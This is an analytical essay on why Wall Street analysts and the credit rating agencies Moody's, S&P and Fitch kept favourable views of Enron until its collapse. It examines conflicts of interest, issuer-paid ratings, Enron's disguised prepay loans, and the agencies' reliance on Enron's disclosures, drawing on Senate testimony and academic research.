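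The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 18112* (2003) describes a case similar to Merrill's at UBS Warburg, quoting an analyst who had kept doubts about a drug company's main product out of his published research because the company was "a very important client".

Emails reveal motives but not how common the problem was. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Analysts at the banks that had underwritten the sale were more optimistic than those at other brokers, and the shares they recommended performed worse before, during and after the recommendation. These analysts may have been sincerely too hopeful, since companies hire the bank that thinks most highly of them, but investors would still lose money.

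In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000, recording who moved to more or less prestigious firms. Accurate forecasters tended to make better moves, as did analysts who were more optimistic than equally accurate peers. Accuracy mattered less to these moves, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies that their own firm had underwritten. This resembles the selection for optimism that Olson's case suggests, but in a much larger group.

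*Which Types of Analyst Firms Are More Optimistic?* (Amanda Cowen, Boris Groysberg and Paul Healy, 2006) found that analysts at firms with underwriting business were less optimistic on average than those at brokers without any, especially if they worked for the most prestigious underwriters. The paper attributed much of the optimism to the pursuit of trading commissions, which means that removing investment banking would not eliminate the bias. This is consistent with Michaely and Womack's result, since a large bank can be cautious in general and still favour its own clients.

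In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (2008), Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen used data on how analysts' employers earned their revenue. Analysts gave higher recommendations where their conflicts of interest were larger, especially during the late-1990s boom. However, share prices reacted to rating changes as if investors had already allowed for the conflicts. Enron's share price likewise fell throughout 2001 despite the buy ratings. Small investors who trusted those ratings had less protection.

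### Bias or honest error?

The four analysts denied bias in specific terms. Feygin told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he was completely free in his recommendations and that his pay did not depend on them. Launer said he had never felt pressure from Enron or from any banker. His two sons had each owned 100 Enron shares until December 2001, and his mother held an Enron bond that had since defaulted. The holdings were small, but they suggest he believed what he wrote. Niles pointed out that an analyst's livelihood ultimately depends on being right.

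Senator Robert Bennett, a former chief executive, offered an innocent explanation. He had seen sceptical analysts study a company, grow attached to it and keep recommending it as it declined, even when their own firms lost money on the shares. This account fits Launer well, but it does not rule out bias, because banks could give such analysts better careers than colleagues who had more doubts.

Private messages could separate the two explanations. If an analyst praised Enron in public and disparaged it to colleagues, as Merrill's internet analysts did with other companies, the case for dishonesty would be strong. The committee published no such message about Enron, but its inquiry was limited and could have missed one. Spitzer had needed ten months to build his case against Merrill. The closest evidence comes from James Chanos, an investor who was betting against Enron. He testified that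 he met analysts from CSFB and Salomon Smith Barney in early 2001 and that one of them called Enron a "trust me" story. Launer and Niles confirmed the meetings but did not say that they had doubts at the time. An analyst who trusted Enron could equally have made the remark.

Another test is to compare analysts who had the same public information but different incentives. Six of eight independent investment newsletters advised selling Enron before November 2001, which suggests that incentives mattered. But the fifteen buy ratings in mid-October included one from Bernstein, a research house that did no investment banking, so honest error could plausibly explain much of the optimism up to then. It explains less well why hardly anyone said "sell" in the following weeks, when the news should have changed an honest optimist's mind. Even in those weeks, Niles cut his rating by two levels although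 Citigroup had money in Fastow's partnerships.

Olson's later record is also hard to explain simply. In June 2001 he told a magazine, "I don't know an analyst worth his salt who can seriously analyze Enron." Lay complained in a handwritten note to Olson's boss, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Yet in late September, when Merrill's bankers could no longer pressure him, Olson rated Enron a strong buy. In Hart Energy's *Restoring Analyst Independence*, he blamed the analysts' failure on both Enron's lack of disclosure and "the primacy of investment banking."

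## Did being paid by the companies they rated bias the agencies?

Moody's, S&P and Fitch earned most of their income from the companies they rated, and those companies wanted higher ratings. However, the agencies did not sell shares or advise on mergers, so they had no investment bankers to complain about a harsh rating. Joseph Lieberman, chair of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, told the agencies' witnesses in March 2002 that nobody was accusing them of conflicts of interest.

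### From subscribers to issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. The agencies needed new customers because photocopying had hurt their subscriptions, but this does not explain why companies agreed to pay.

Companies probably paid for ratings partly because of the law. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, required them to count bonds below investment grade at a discount, and later barred them from buying such bonds. States adopted similar rules for their own banks, pension funds and insurers, and the SEC adopted one for brokers in 1975. A company without a good rating lost potential lenders, so it had a reason to pay for one even if investors already knew its finances well.

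### How much could one client matter?

The usual rating fee of 2 to 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) comes to $200,000 to $300,000 on a $1 billion bond. That is less than 0.04% of Moody's 2001 revenue of $797 million. Enron borrowed often and paid more. Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Cornell, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Enron paid Moody's $1.5 million to $2 million a year. Even $2 million was less than Moody's average daily revenue in 2001, which was about $2.2 million.

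Enron's fees made up between 0.19% and 0.25% of Moody's revenue, and on those figures Moody's had little reason to risk its reputation for Enron. Merrill Lynch had made the same defence, and Enron's fees came to about 0.23% of the revenue it cited. Enron's complaint about Olson still reached Merrill's president, because the bankers in one office depended on the account. Sean Egan, co-founder of Egan-Jones, a small rating agency paid by investors instead of issuers, also rejected the defence in *The Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Capital Markets* (Egan, 2005). He told senators that Merrill's Henry Blodget and Citigroup's Jack Grubman had likewise brought in only a small part of their firms' revenue.

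It therefore matters whether anyone inside an agency depended on Enron as Merrill's Houston bankers did. Ronald Barone, who oversaw S&P's Enron rating, testified that analysts' pay did not depend at all on the performance of the companies they rated. That testimony did not cover whether their pay depended on the fees those companies paid S&P. Several people also voted on each rating in committee. Egan doubted that this helped much, since one analyst usually covered the company and the others could probably tell what their superiors wanted. The Senate committee's staff interviewed officials at all three agencies, and their report describes nothing like the Merrill memos.

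One client's share of revenue is also a poor measure of the conflict if an agency is lenient with everybody. A strict agency could lose many issuers at once if they could go elsewhere. Egan's partner Bruce Jones, a former Moody's analyst, called the fee "a built-in conflict" for this reason. The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs thought it unclear how much the conflict mattered, because issuers had to buy a rating from one of very few firms. Enron could hardly have dismissed S&P or Moody's. By Egan's own account, the two collected over 90% of the industry's revenue and did not compete, because a bond issue normally needed two ratings.

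Fitch was easier to do without than Moody's or S&P, so if fear of losing fees had driven the ratings, Fitch should have been the most lenient of the three. Instead it made the deepest cut of early November, two notches on the 5th, and gave Enron the lowest grade of the three on 28 November. The evidence comes from only one company, but it counts against the simplest version of the claim that fees biased the ratings.

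A dominant agency could also put pressure on issuers. In the mid-1990s a Colorado school district hired another agency to rate its bonds, and Moody's published a rating anyway. The district considered the rating unfairly low, said it had to reprice the bonds at a cost of more than $750,000, and sued without success. If its complaint was right, issuers had reason to fear the agencies, and the resulting bias would do more to hurt issuers that didn't pay than to help those that did.

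Enron's fees also failed to get it the upgrade it most wanted. It campaigned for one for years, but S&P left its rating at BBB+ from December 1995 until November 2001. Moody's did not raise its rating when Enron's share price doubled, and Fitch rated more than 60% of the companies in its power group above Enron. The fees could still have made the agencies slower to cut a rating, or less curious about what lay behind the accounts.

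### The "regulatory licence"

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in a 1999 article that the agencies mainly sold a "regulatory licence", not information. Because many rules on what investors may own depend on ratings, a high rating is worth money to the issuer even if it gives investors no new information. For example, a company might borrow $1 billion at half a percentage point less because its rating allows insurers and pension funds to buy its bonds. It would save $5 million a year for a fee of at most $300,000, even if every buyer had done its own analysis.

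Bad ratings would normally lose an agency customers, but it can keep them as long as its approval counts in law and few others can offer it. This would encourage carelessness more than favouritism. Macey told the Senate that guaranteed demand left the agencies with little incentive except to keep their costs down. Moody's could have afforded to do more, since its operating income in 2001 was $399 million, half of its revenue. If Enron was a typical client, Moody's had $750,000 to $1 million of Enron's annual fee left after expenses.

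Enron's last weeks fit this account well. According to Macey, the price of Enron's bonds fell from $85 to $35 in the two weeks before the agencies cut its rating to junk. By then, investors had already judged for themselves how likely Enron was to pay, and the rating was still useful mainly for showing whether the rules allowed them to hold the bonds.

But some people treated the ratings as information, including the stock analyst who told the Senate that the agencies' confidence had supported his "buy" recommendation. The agencies encouraged this. S&P's Enron analyst, Todd Shipman, said on television on 29 October that Enron's chance of keeping a similar rating was "excellent in the long term". Partnoy's argument explains how the agencies could be wrong about Enron without much harm to themselves, but it doesn't explain why they would have wanted to be.

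The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs took a similar view. They blamed a lack of diligence and accountability, and wrote that the agencies had not asked probing questions. The argument that issuers had no choice implies that the agencies had little need to flatter them, but also little need to work hard for anyone else.

### Could reputation keep them honest?

Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, gave the Senate the main argument in the agencies' defence. A rating is useful to an issuer only while investors trust the agency, so an agency that sells a false rating for one fee puts all its other fees at risk. Schwarcz also pointed to the agencies' record. In S&P's data on more than 9,000 companies, an A-rated company had an 88% chance of having the same rating at the end of the year. He considered Enron an anomaly, caused by missing or fraudulent information,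 and said that ratings do not cover the risk of fraud.

Research summarised in Penn State Smeal's *Does Reputation Matter to Rating Agencies?* gives some support to the idea that concern for their reputations makes agencies more careful. High-risk companies that later went bankrupt were much less likely than others to have had the wrong rating. Samuel Bonsall, one of the researchers, said that the agencies protect their reputations by putting their best analysts on such companies. That practice would not have helped with Enron if the agencies did not see it as high-risk until October 2001.

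The Senate staff had a good answer to the argument from the agencies' record. Most companies are honest, so an agency can be right about most of them without looking far beyond their accounts. If 99 companies in 100 report truthfully, an agency that believes all of them will be misled about only one. A good record therefore cannot show whether an agency would catch the rare company that lies. Schwarcz conceded that the usual default statistics can miss a company that, like Enron, loses its investment grade just before it defaults.

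Egan called the reputation argument "the Arthur Andersen defense", after Enron's auditor, which had also said it would never risk its good name. Andersen did lose its business after Enron, so a gatekeeper can suffer severely for damaging its reputation, but only after investors have lost their money. The rating agencies did not suffer a similar loss. In February 2005, Egan said Moody's operating earnings had grown 230% over four years. Much of that growth could have come from heavier borrowing by companies, but it shows no sign of customers leaving because of Enron.

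### Protection from lawsuits

The agencies also had unusual protection from lawsuits, which might otherwise have made up for these weak incentives. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows investors in a public offering to sue experts quoted in the company's filing, such as auditors, if their statements were misleading. The experts must then show that they took reasonable care. From 1982 until Congress ended it in 2010, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted ratings from NRSROs, but not those from other agencies. A company that quoted Egan-Jones in a filing would have needed its consent, and giving consent would have exposed Egan-Jones to claims that Moody's did not face.

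The agencies' second defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They argued that ratings were opinions like those in a newspaper, and Fitch's general counsel called a rating "the world's shortest editorial". Courts largely agreed. When Orange County, California, accused S&P of rating its bonds negligently, a federal court held in 1999 that negligence was not enough and that the county had to prove "actual malice", meaning that S&P knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. In a 1993 case, another court treated S&P as a journalist and let it withhold records of its communications with an airline.

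The agencies wanted their ratings to have official legal weight, but they also wanted the legal freedom of a newspaper columnist. The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs objected that no law makes a newspaper's editorial a condition for selling bonds. The agencies also argued that the law on investment advisers did not bind them because it exempts publishers, although all three had registered under it voluntarily. The SEC examined their records, staffing and internal controls about every five years. It did not question the ratings, and it had never taken action against an agency over one.

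A Connecticut waste authority's lawsuit over Enron tested the agencies' free-speech defence. The Connecticut Resources Recovery Authority had lent $220 million to an Enron affiliate, according to federal judge Eginton's *Ruling on Plaintiff's Motion to Remand*. The state's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, sued the three agencies on its behalf, along with Enron's officers, banks, law firms and auditor. Blumenthal said this was the first suit against the agencies over Enron, the Yale Daily News reported. In 2005, the federal court in Houston that handled the Enron cases dismissed the negligence claim against the agencies in *In Re Enron Corp. Securities, Derivative*, because the First Amendment protected their ratings. Under that ruling, even if the Senate staff were right that the agencies had been careless, an investor could not recover losses on that ground.

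### What happened when S&P changed who paid

The best evidence on the effect of charging issuers comes from the four years in which Moody's did so while S&P still charged investors. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until it began charging issuers in July 1974, then rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy cannot easily explain this rise, because they would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

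S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The average rise across the sample was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues calculated that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974. At 2002 fee rates, an issuer would have earned back the cost of its rating within four months.

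Higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with those of agencies that charged investors. On this interpretation, S&P's earlier ratings were too low. That is possible, since a company may tell more to an agency it has hired. But better information does not clearly explain why ratings rose only where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

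A later change at Moody's points more clearly to bias. In 2000 it became a separately listed company, with its own shareholders to satisfy. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that its ratings then became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, particularly for clients where its conflict of interest was greater. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative.

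Both comparisons included ordinary corporate bonds like Enron's, so their results suggest that the problem extended beyond complex products built from mortgages and other debts. The agencies have argued, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts, that their inaccurate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were confined to those products. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays on the ground that higher-rated products defaulted less often even in that crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked the products roughly correctly, but they could still have rated all of them too highly.

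The measured effect is too small to explain why Enron was rated investment grade for most of 2001. A category has three notches, so a fifth of a category is about 0.6 of a notch, and Enron was three notches above junk until 29 October. It would still have been investment grade without a bias of that size. The effect could have mattered more from 9 November, when both S&P and Moody's rated Enron one notch above junk. Even then, Enron's ratings did not fit the pattern that Kedia and colleagues found. Moody's cut Enron's rating before S&P did, and its committee had voted for junk on 7 November, when S&P still rated Enron BBB.

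### Egan-Jones and Enron

Egan-Jones is an obvious comparison because investors paid for its ratings. It began issuing them in December 1995, and by 2005 it had about 400 clients, mainly institutional investors and brokers. Egan gave the Senate a dated list of its Enron ratings.

| Date (2001) | Egan-Jones | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | BBB | BBB+ | Baa1 |
| 23 October | BBB- | BBB+ | Baa1 |
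| 26 October | BB+ (junk) | BBB+ | Baa1 |
| 1 November | BB | BBB | Baa2 |
| 7 November | BB- | BBB | Baa2 |
| 9 November | BB | BBB- | Baa3 |
| 26 November | BB- | BBB- | Baa3 |
| 28 November | C | B- | B2 |

Egan had a reason to make his firm look good, because it had applied for NRSRO status in 1998 and was still waiting. But the dates he gave for S&P's and Moody's cuts up to 28 November match the Senate committee's, which makes the rest of his list more credible. Egan-Jones first downgraded Enron four months before Moody's did, and cut it to junk 33 days before any of the three big agencies did.

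That lead was useful, but Egan-Jones did not foresee the collapse either. It did not cut Enron to junk until nine days after the *Wall Street Journal* story, when the shares had already fallen to $15.40. On 9 November it raised Enron's rating by a notch, which suggests that the Dynegy merger also impressed an agency that Enron did not pay. Six days before the bankruptcy it still rated Enron BB-, a grade at which most borrowers survive for years.

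Egan-Jones also cut WorldCom to junk more than nine months before Moody's or S&P did. WorldCom, a telephone company, went bankrupt in July 2002. But a list of failures leaves out false alarms, in which an agency downgrades a company that then recovers. Egan also cited a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that covered all of his firm's ratings. When S&P changed a BBB- rating, it tended to move in the direction Egan-Jones had already taken.

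William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Mark Soliman made a broader comparison with Moody's, which Stanford GSB's *The Bond-Rating System Isn't Broken* describes. They checked how closely each agency's ratings followed share and bond prices, and which agency moved first. Egan-Jones followed prices more closely and was well ahead of Moody's on good news. Moody's did better on bad news and at predicting default, the reverse of what happened with Enron. (Egan quoted a line calling Egan-Jones "the leader" and Moody's "the laggard", apparently from an earlier version of the same study.)

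The researchers attributed the difference to the needs of each agency's clients. Many large institutions must sell a bond that falls below investment grade, and selling is expensive, so they prefer ratings that change only when a company's long-term prospects do. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and cut more companies to junk. An investor who trades on news may accept some false alarms in return for an early warning, but a pension fund may not, because it has to sell each time a bond is cut to junk.

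Charging investors can also bias ratings. Insurers and other regulated investors may want a high-yielding bond to have a good rating so that it costs less to hold. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher yields. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a study in which a client's position in a company influenced the ratings participants gave that company, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors. Egan told the Senate that most of his firm's ratings had been above those of Moody's and S&P in the previous two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only issuers' money pushes ratings up.

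Egan-Jones and Moody's differed in official status as well as in who paid them. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which covers 1997 to 2007, treats the source of the fee as the key distinction, while Beaver and his colleagues emphasise Moody's official status. The Enron case cannot separate the effects of the two. In 2001 no federal capital rule depended on Egan-Jones's opinion, and the known rating triggers in Enron's contracts referred to the three big agencies. Egan-Jones could therefore call Enron junk on 26 October without making any debt under those contracts fall due.

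## How far did they depend on what Enron told them?

The agencies' main defence was that Enron had lied to them. Barone of S&P told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in March 2002, "This was not a ratings problem. This was a fraud problem." Fraud does explain part of what the agencies missed, because Enron hid billions of dollars in loans from them. But Enron also disclosed its dealings with Fastow's partnerships, in language few readers could follow, and it openly refused to tell the agencies how much of its profit came from trading.

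### Loans disguised as gas trades

In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays now for gas or oil that the seller will deliver later. Enron's prepays were circles of trades in which the price of the gas cancelled out and only a loan remained. The last one closed on 28 September 2001, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Case History* (2002) sets out its terms. The money came from the bank J.P. Morgan Chase and passed through Mahonia, a company that lawyers in Jersey had created for the bank. There were three contracts:

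- Chase paid Mahonia $350 million. In return, Mahonia promised to pay Chase the market price of about 128 million units of gas on 26 March 2002.
- Mahonia paid the $350 million to Enron, and Enron made Mahonia the same promise.
- Chase promised to pay Enron the market price of the same quantity of gas on the same day. In return, Enron promised Chase a fixed $2.7826 a unit, or $355.96 million.

If gas cost $3 a unit in March, Enron would owe Mahonia $384 million, Mahonia would owe Chase $384 million, and Chase would owe Enron $384 million. At $2 a unit, each would owe $256 million. Either way, the three payments cancel. Enron still owes Chase the fixed $356 million for the $350 million it received in September, which makes the deal a six-month loan at an annual rate of 3.44%.

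If Enron had borrowed the money openly, its reported debt would have risen by $350 million. Calling the deal a trade let Enron count the cash as operating cash flow and the obligation as a trading liability. Its trading liabilities came to about $20 billion in 2000, and Enron did not show how much of that was prepays. Roach (2002), in *The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse*, told senators that Enron had raised more than $8 billion this way over about six years, mostly from Chase and Citigroup. On its tax returns, Enron treated the same deals as loans so that it could deduct the interest.

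Debt and operating cash flow mattered most to Enron's rating. In *Accounting Treatment of Prepays; Effect of Enron's Financial Statement* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recalculated Enron's 2000 accounts, counting the $4 billion in outstanding prepays as debt.

| Enron in 2000 | As reported | With prepays as debt |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $10.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
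| Debt as a share of total capital | 40.9% | 49.0% |
| Cash from operations | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Interest coverage | 4.07 | 2.37 |

Interest coverage measures how easily a company can pay its fixed charges, which here were interest, rent and dividends on preferred shares. The subcommittee's staff added those charges to cash from operations and divided the total by the charges. On Enron's reported figures, in billions of dollars, the ratio was (3.25 + 1.06) ÷ 1.06, or 4.07. Counting the prepays as debt reduces cash from operations by about $1.5 billion and adds $200 million in interest, which lowers the ratio to (1.72 + 1.26) ÷ 1.26, or 2.37.

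Enron's reported coverage of 4.07 was typical of a company rated A-, and its true coverage of 2.37 was typical of one rated BBB-, three notches lower. The staff took these averages from one of Enron's own presentations. Enron was actually rated BBB+, a notch below what its reported coverage suggested. Judged only by its true coverage, it would have been rated BBB-, which is still investment grade. If the agencies had again gone a notch lower than the ratio suggested, they would have rated it junk. This is only a rough guide, because no agency set ratings by a single ratio, and S&P was already adding $2 billion to $4 billion of other off-balance-sheet obligations to Enron's debt. Still, it suggests that the prepays had a much larger effect on the rating than any that researchers have attributed to fees.

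The rating agencies had little chance of finding the prepays in Enron's accounts. Their analysts told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had known nothing about the prepays before the bankruptcy, according to the subcommittee's *Knowledge and Participation of Financial Institutions in Enron Prepays*. In a presentation, Enron called prepays "a sensitive topic" for rating agencies and investors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, recommended fuller disclosure, but Enron's chief accounting officer declined.

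Even the banks knew only about their own deals. When Chase employees learned in October 2001 that Enron had $5 billion in prepays, one emailed the figure with nine exclamation marks to another, who replied "shutup and delete this email". In April 2001, bankers at Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney estimated that Enron's debt was 57% to 92% higher than the company reported, partly because they counted the prepays they knew of.

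### What Enron told the agencies in private

Enron used its private conversations with the agencies to mislead them. In autumn 1999 it began campaigning for a higher rating, and S&P asked for full information on Enron's off-balance-sheet partnerships. Enron responded with presentations in October 1999 and January 2000 that it called a "kitchen sink" analysis, meaning that it had left nothing out, but they did not mention Chewco, LJM1 or LJM2. S&P later gave copies of the presentations to the U.S. Senate and called them "materially false and misleading".

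Moody's received a similar presentation. Diaz wrote that after reviewing it, Moody's raised Enron from Baa2 to Baa1 on 23 March 2000, which matched the ratings from S&P and Fitch. False information probably helped Enron gain that notch. Diaz also complained that Enron had not disclosed the Raptors, but that is only partly fair, because Enron did not start hedging through them until 2000 and could not have described them in 1999.

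Fitch seems to have learned very little from its access. Its Enron analyst, Ralph Pellecchia, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the figures Enron gave him on off-balance-sheet debt and guarantees matched those it had published. Enron had also described the LJM deals to Fitch as a way of passing risk to sophisticated investors. The exemption from Regulation FD gave the agencies some true information that small investors probably lacked, such as the terms of certain privately sold debts that Enron might have to repay, but it did not get them an honest account of everything Enron owed.

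Timothy DeSpain, an assistant treasurer at Enron and one of the rating agencies' regular contacts, later admitted in court that he had misled them. According to the Department of Justice, he and others told the agencies that Enron was raising cash by selling trading contracts, when much of the cash came from prepays, which Enron would have to repay. DeSpain pleaded guilty in October 2004 to conspiracy to commit securities fraud. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he admitted that from 1999 to autumn 2001 he and his superiors had falsely described the cash flows from Enron's unregulated businesses as stable and predictable.

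The SEC's *Timothy A. DeSpain* (2005) announced a civil case against DeSpain for giving the agencies false information, and a ban on his serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC alleged in its complaint that his superiors had directed him to do so. He settled for $300,000, according to JURIST's *Former Enron exec settles fraud charges with SEC for $300,000* (2005). CFO reported that the criminal court sentenced him to four years' probation and a $10,000 fine, and that the judge praised his cooperation with prosecutors. His plea is the best support for the agencies' defence, because it does not depend on their account of what Enron told them.

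### Footnote 16

Enron described its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in note 16 to its accounts for 2000, "Related Party Transactions", which the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reprinted in full. Enron wrote that it had done business with partnerships "whose general partner's managing member is a senior officer of Enron". It reported putting about $1.2 billion in assets, including its own shares and rights to more of them, into new entities. It also reported hedging some of its investments with those entities and booking about $500 million in revenue from the hedges, which offset changes in the value of the investments.

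These were the Raptors, though Enron did not name them. A patient reader could work out that Enron had avoided reporting large losses by trading with entities it had funded largely with its own shares, and that one of its senior officers was involved on the other side of the trades. But the reader could not have learned who the officer was, how much he was earning or whether the entities could pay what they owed.

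Moody's and Fitch told the committee's staff that they had not understood exactly what the footnote referred to. The agencies cared only about how the deals affected cash flow, and they believed Enron had disclosed that elsewhere. This might be reasonable for a minor transaction, but when a company's own officer is on the other side of its deals, the prices may be false, which would make the reported profits and cash flows false too. Diaz conceded at the hearing that Moody's could have "dug more into" the footnote.

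S&P's analysts assumed that Enron's footnote about partnerships with a senior officer described Whitewing, Osprey and Marlin, off-balance-sheet entities they knew because S&P had rated some of their debt. They did not ask Enron whether this was right. The footnote gave them reason to doubt it, because it mentioned a trust in which "the Related Party and Whitewing" both held interests, which meant that Whitewing was separate from those partnerships.

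They could also have checked Enron's proxy statement, the document that a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. In the one it filed publicly on 27 March 2001, more than six months before the *Wall Street Journal* story, Enron named LJM2 and identified Fastow as its general partner. Yet Barone testified that Enron had misled S&P by failing to disclose the LJM partnerships. Enron had left them out of its presentations, but S&P's analysts told the staff that they did not read Enron's proxy statements and did not know how the information there might differ from the annual report.

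Launer had claimed the opposite in October 2001, when he wrote that Enron had fully disclosed the partnerships. Both men overstated their case. Enron had published enough to raise serious questions, and some outsiders who read the same filings became suspicious, but answering those questions required information that Enron had not published.

### The figures Enron refused to provide

Enron combined its trading profits with those of other businesses in what it called its wholesale division. The agencies asked to see the trading results separately. Pamela Stumpp, the chief credit officer of Moody's, told the committee's staff that this information was "fundamental" to judging a company's credit. Enron said it did not have that kind of detail, and the agencies accepted this.

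The staff thought the answer was either untrue or a sign of trouble, because a company has to know how each of its businesses is doing. The agencies knew Enron was hard to understand. When *Fortune* magazine asked in early 2001 how Enron made its money, S&P's Shipman replied, "If you figure it out, let me know."

All three agencies told the staff that they could withdraw a rating if a company did not give them enough information, but none of them mentioned this possibility to Enron. Glenn Reynolds, who ran the independent research firm CreditSights, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that a company's refusal to answer a crucial question should lead to withdrawal or even a downgrade. Enron badly wanted to keep its rating, so the threat might have made it disclose more. The figures might still have been dishonest, given what Enron had put in its presentations.

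Reynolds also said the agencies should have looked first at how much credit each of Enron's trading partners was giving it. If those partners became nervous, they could all demand collateral at once, which can drain a trading company's cash in days. He said analysts who cover brokerage firms check this routinely, but that it was less common with utilities. The agencies' power and utilities teams rated Enron, which may help explain the omission.

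### S&P's assurance that there were "no more surprises"

By October 2001 the agencies had reason to distrust what Enron told them. After Skilling resigned in August, Moody's asked whether any write-downs were coming, and Enron's managers said no. In early October DeSpain called Moody's and S&P to say that Enron would write off $1 billion and cut its equity by $1.2 billion, which he described only as an accounting adjustment. Diaz testified that Moody's was not satisfied with Enron's explanation and put the rating on review on 16 October. But according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, neither agency seems to have pressed for a clear account of the accounting error, and neither asked Lay about it when he called them around 12 October.

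S&P went further and reassured the public. On 29 October, Shipman said on television that the partnerships were "something that's really in the past" and had no long-term implications for Enron. On 2 November he and Barone held a conference call that anyone could join. Barone told listeners that S&P felt "a great deal of confidence" that Enron had no further surprises in store, and Shipman said he was confident that S&P knew of all Enron's obligations. Barone said it would take more time before everyone could be comfortable that nothing else was "lurking out there", but he said it was unlikely that anything was.

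S&P's confidence came from Greg Whalley and Jeff McMahon, Enron's new president and finance chief. Barone testified that the two men had found no further partnerships with unknown debts and would be surprised if any turned up. S&P stated its confidence publicly even though, as Barone conceded, Enron's managers had said they did not know what else was out there. A special committee of the board had only just begun to investigate.

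Enron announced its restatement six days after the call, and on 19 November it disclosed the $690 million obligation. S&P could not point the committee's staff to any policy on what its analysts were allowed to say in public. Its statements mattered because, as the agencies acknowledged, others in the market believed that rating agencies knew more about a company than any other outsider.

### Why nineteen approvals were worth little more than one

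In mid-October 2001 Enron had a clean audit opinion, three investment-grade ratings and fifteen buy recommendations. Some of these nineteen judgements depended on others, though an investor could easily have taken them as separate. The stock analyst who cited the agencies' inside information to support his "buy" was relying on the agencies. The agencies, in turn, were relying on the auditor. When the committee's staff asked whether they considered how aggressive a company's accounting was, the agencies answered that they relied on the auditors' work.

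Andersen, in turn, sometimes relied on Enron. One of Andersen's rules for counting a prepay as a trade was that the company in the middle must be independent of the bank. Mahonia, the company between Chase and Enron, had £10,000 in capital and no employees, and Chase paid its costs. Before the September 2001 prepay, Andersen asked for written confirmation that Mahonia was independent. An auditor normally sends such a request and receives the reply directly, so that nobody can change it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen let Enron send the request and collect the reply.

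Andersen wanted Mahonia to state that Chase neither owned it nor included it in the bank's consolidated accounts. Mahonia's signed reply mentioned only ownership. In a recorded phone call, employees of Chase and Enron discussed giving the reply its own fax number, with no sign of Chase, so that Mahonia would seem independent. The SEC's staff, a possible outside check, had not reviewed any of Enron's financial filings since 1997.

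Investors lost protection because the agencies and analysts relied on the same accounts instead of checking independently. Suppose an auditor, a rating agency and a stock analyst each miss one fraud in five. If they work independently, all three will miss the same fraud once in 125 cases (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). If the agency accepts the auditor's figures and the analyst accepts the agency's rating, all three will miss it whenever the auditor does, which is once in five. More agencies and analysts using the same accounts would not improve those odds.

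Some reliance of this kind is unavoidable. Pellecchia could not have repeated the auditor's work for every company he covered, and nobody would pay every analyst to do so. The agencies also did some checking of their own. S&P adjusted the published balance sheet for off-balance-sheet debt, and all three agencies counted Enron's complexity against it. But these checks still started from Enron's own figures. Egan-Jones, which had no special access, had rated Enron a notch lower than the three agencies did since June 2001.

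### What the fraud defence covers

Barone told the committee that S&P's analysts were "not forensic accountants" and had no subpoena power. This is a good defence on the prepays. Roach's team, which did have subpoena power, spent seven months investigating Enron's banks and reviewed more than a million pages. An analyst following a dozen other companies could not have done that.

Even here S&P could have done more. Barone and Shipman admitted to the committee's staff that they had never asked Enron to list derivatives that worked like loans, and they could not remember consulting S&P's own derivatives experts. Enron might well have lied in reply, but lying in answer to a direct question is riskier than leaving something out of a presentation.

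The defence does not cover the other failures. Proxy statements are public, so the agencies could read them without a subpoena. The agencies also knew that Enron had not given them its trading results, so it did not deceive them about those. S&P's assurances of 2 November went beyond what Enron's managers had told it.

Barone also argued that managers had reason to tell S&P the truth, because a company that misleads the agency will eventually lose credibility with investors. Senator Fred Thompson called this "a chicken-and-egg deal" and pointed out that executives might prefer to play down bad news and hope that things would improve. Barone's argument works best for a healthy company that expects to borrow for many years, but lenders most need warning about companies close to failure, whose managers may lose everything at once if they tell the truth.

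Lieberman asked the three agencies what they would have done if they had known the truth about Enron. Moody's and Fitch said they would have rated it lower well before 2001. Barone said S&P would have withdrawn its rating. Lieberman replied that this would probably have put Enron out of business.

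## Did fear of causing the collapse delay the downgrade?

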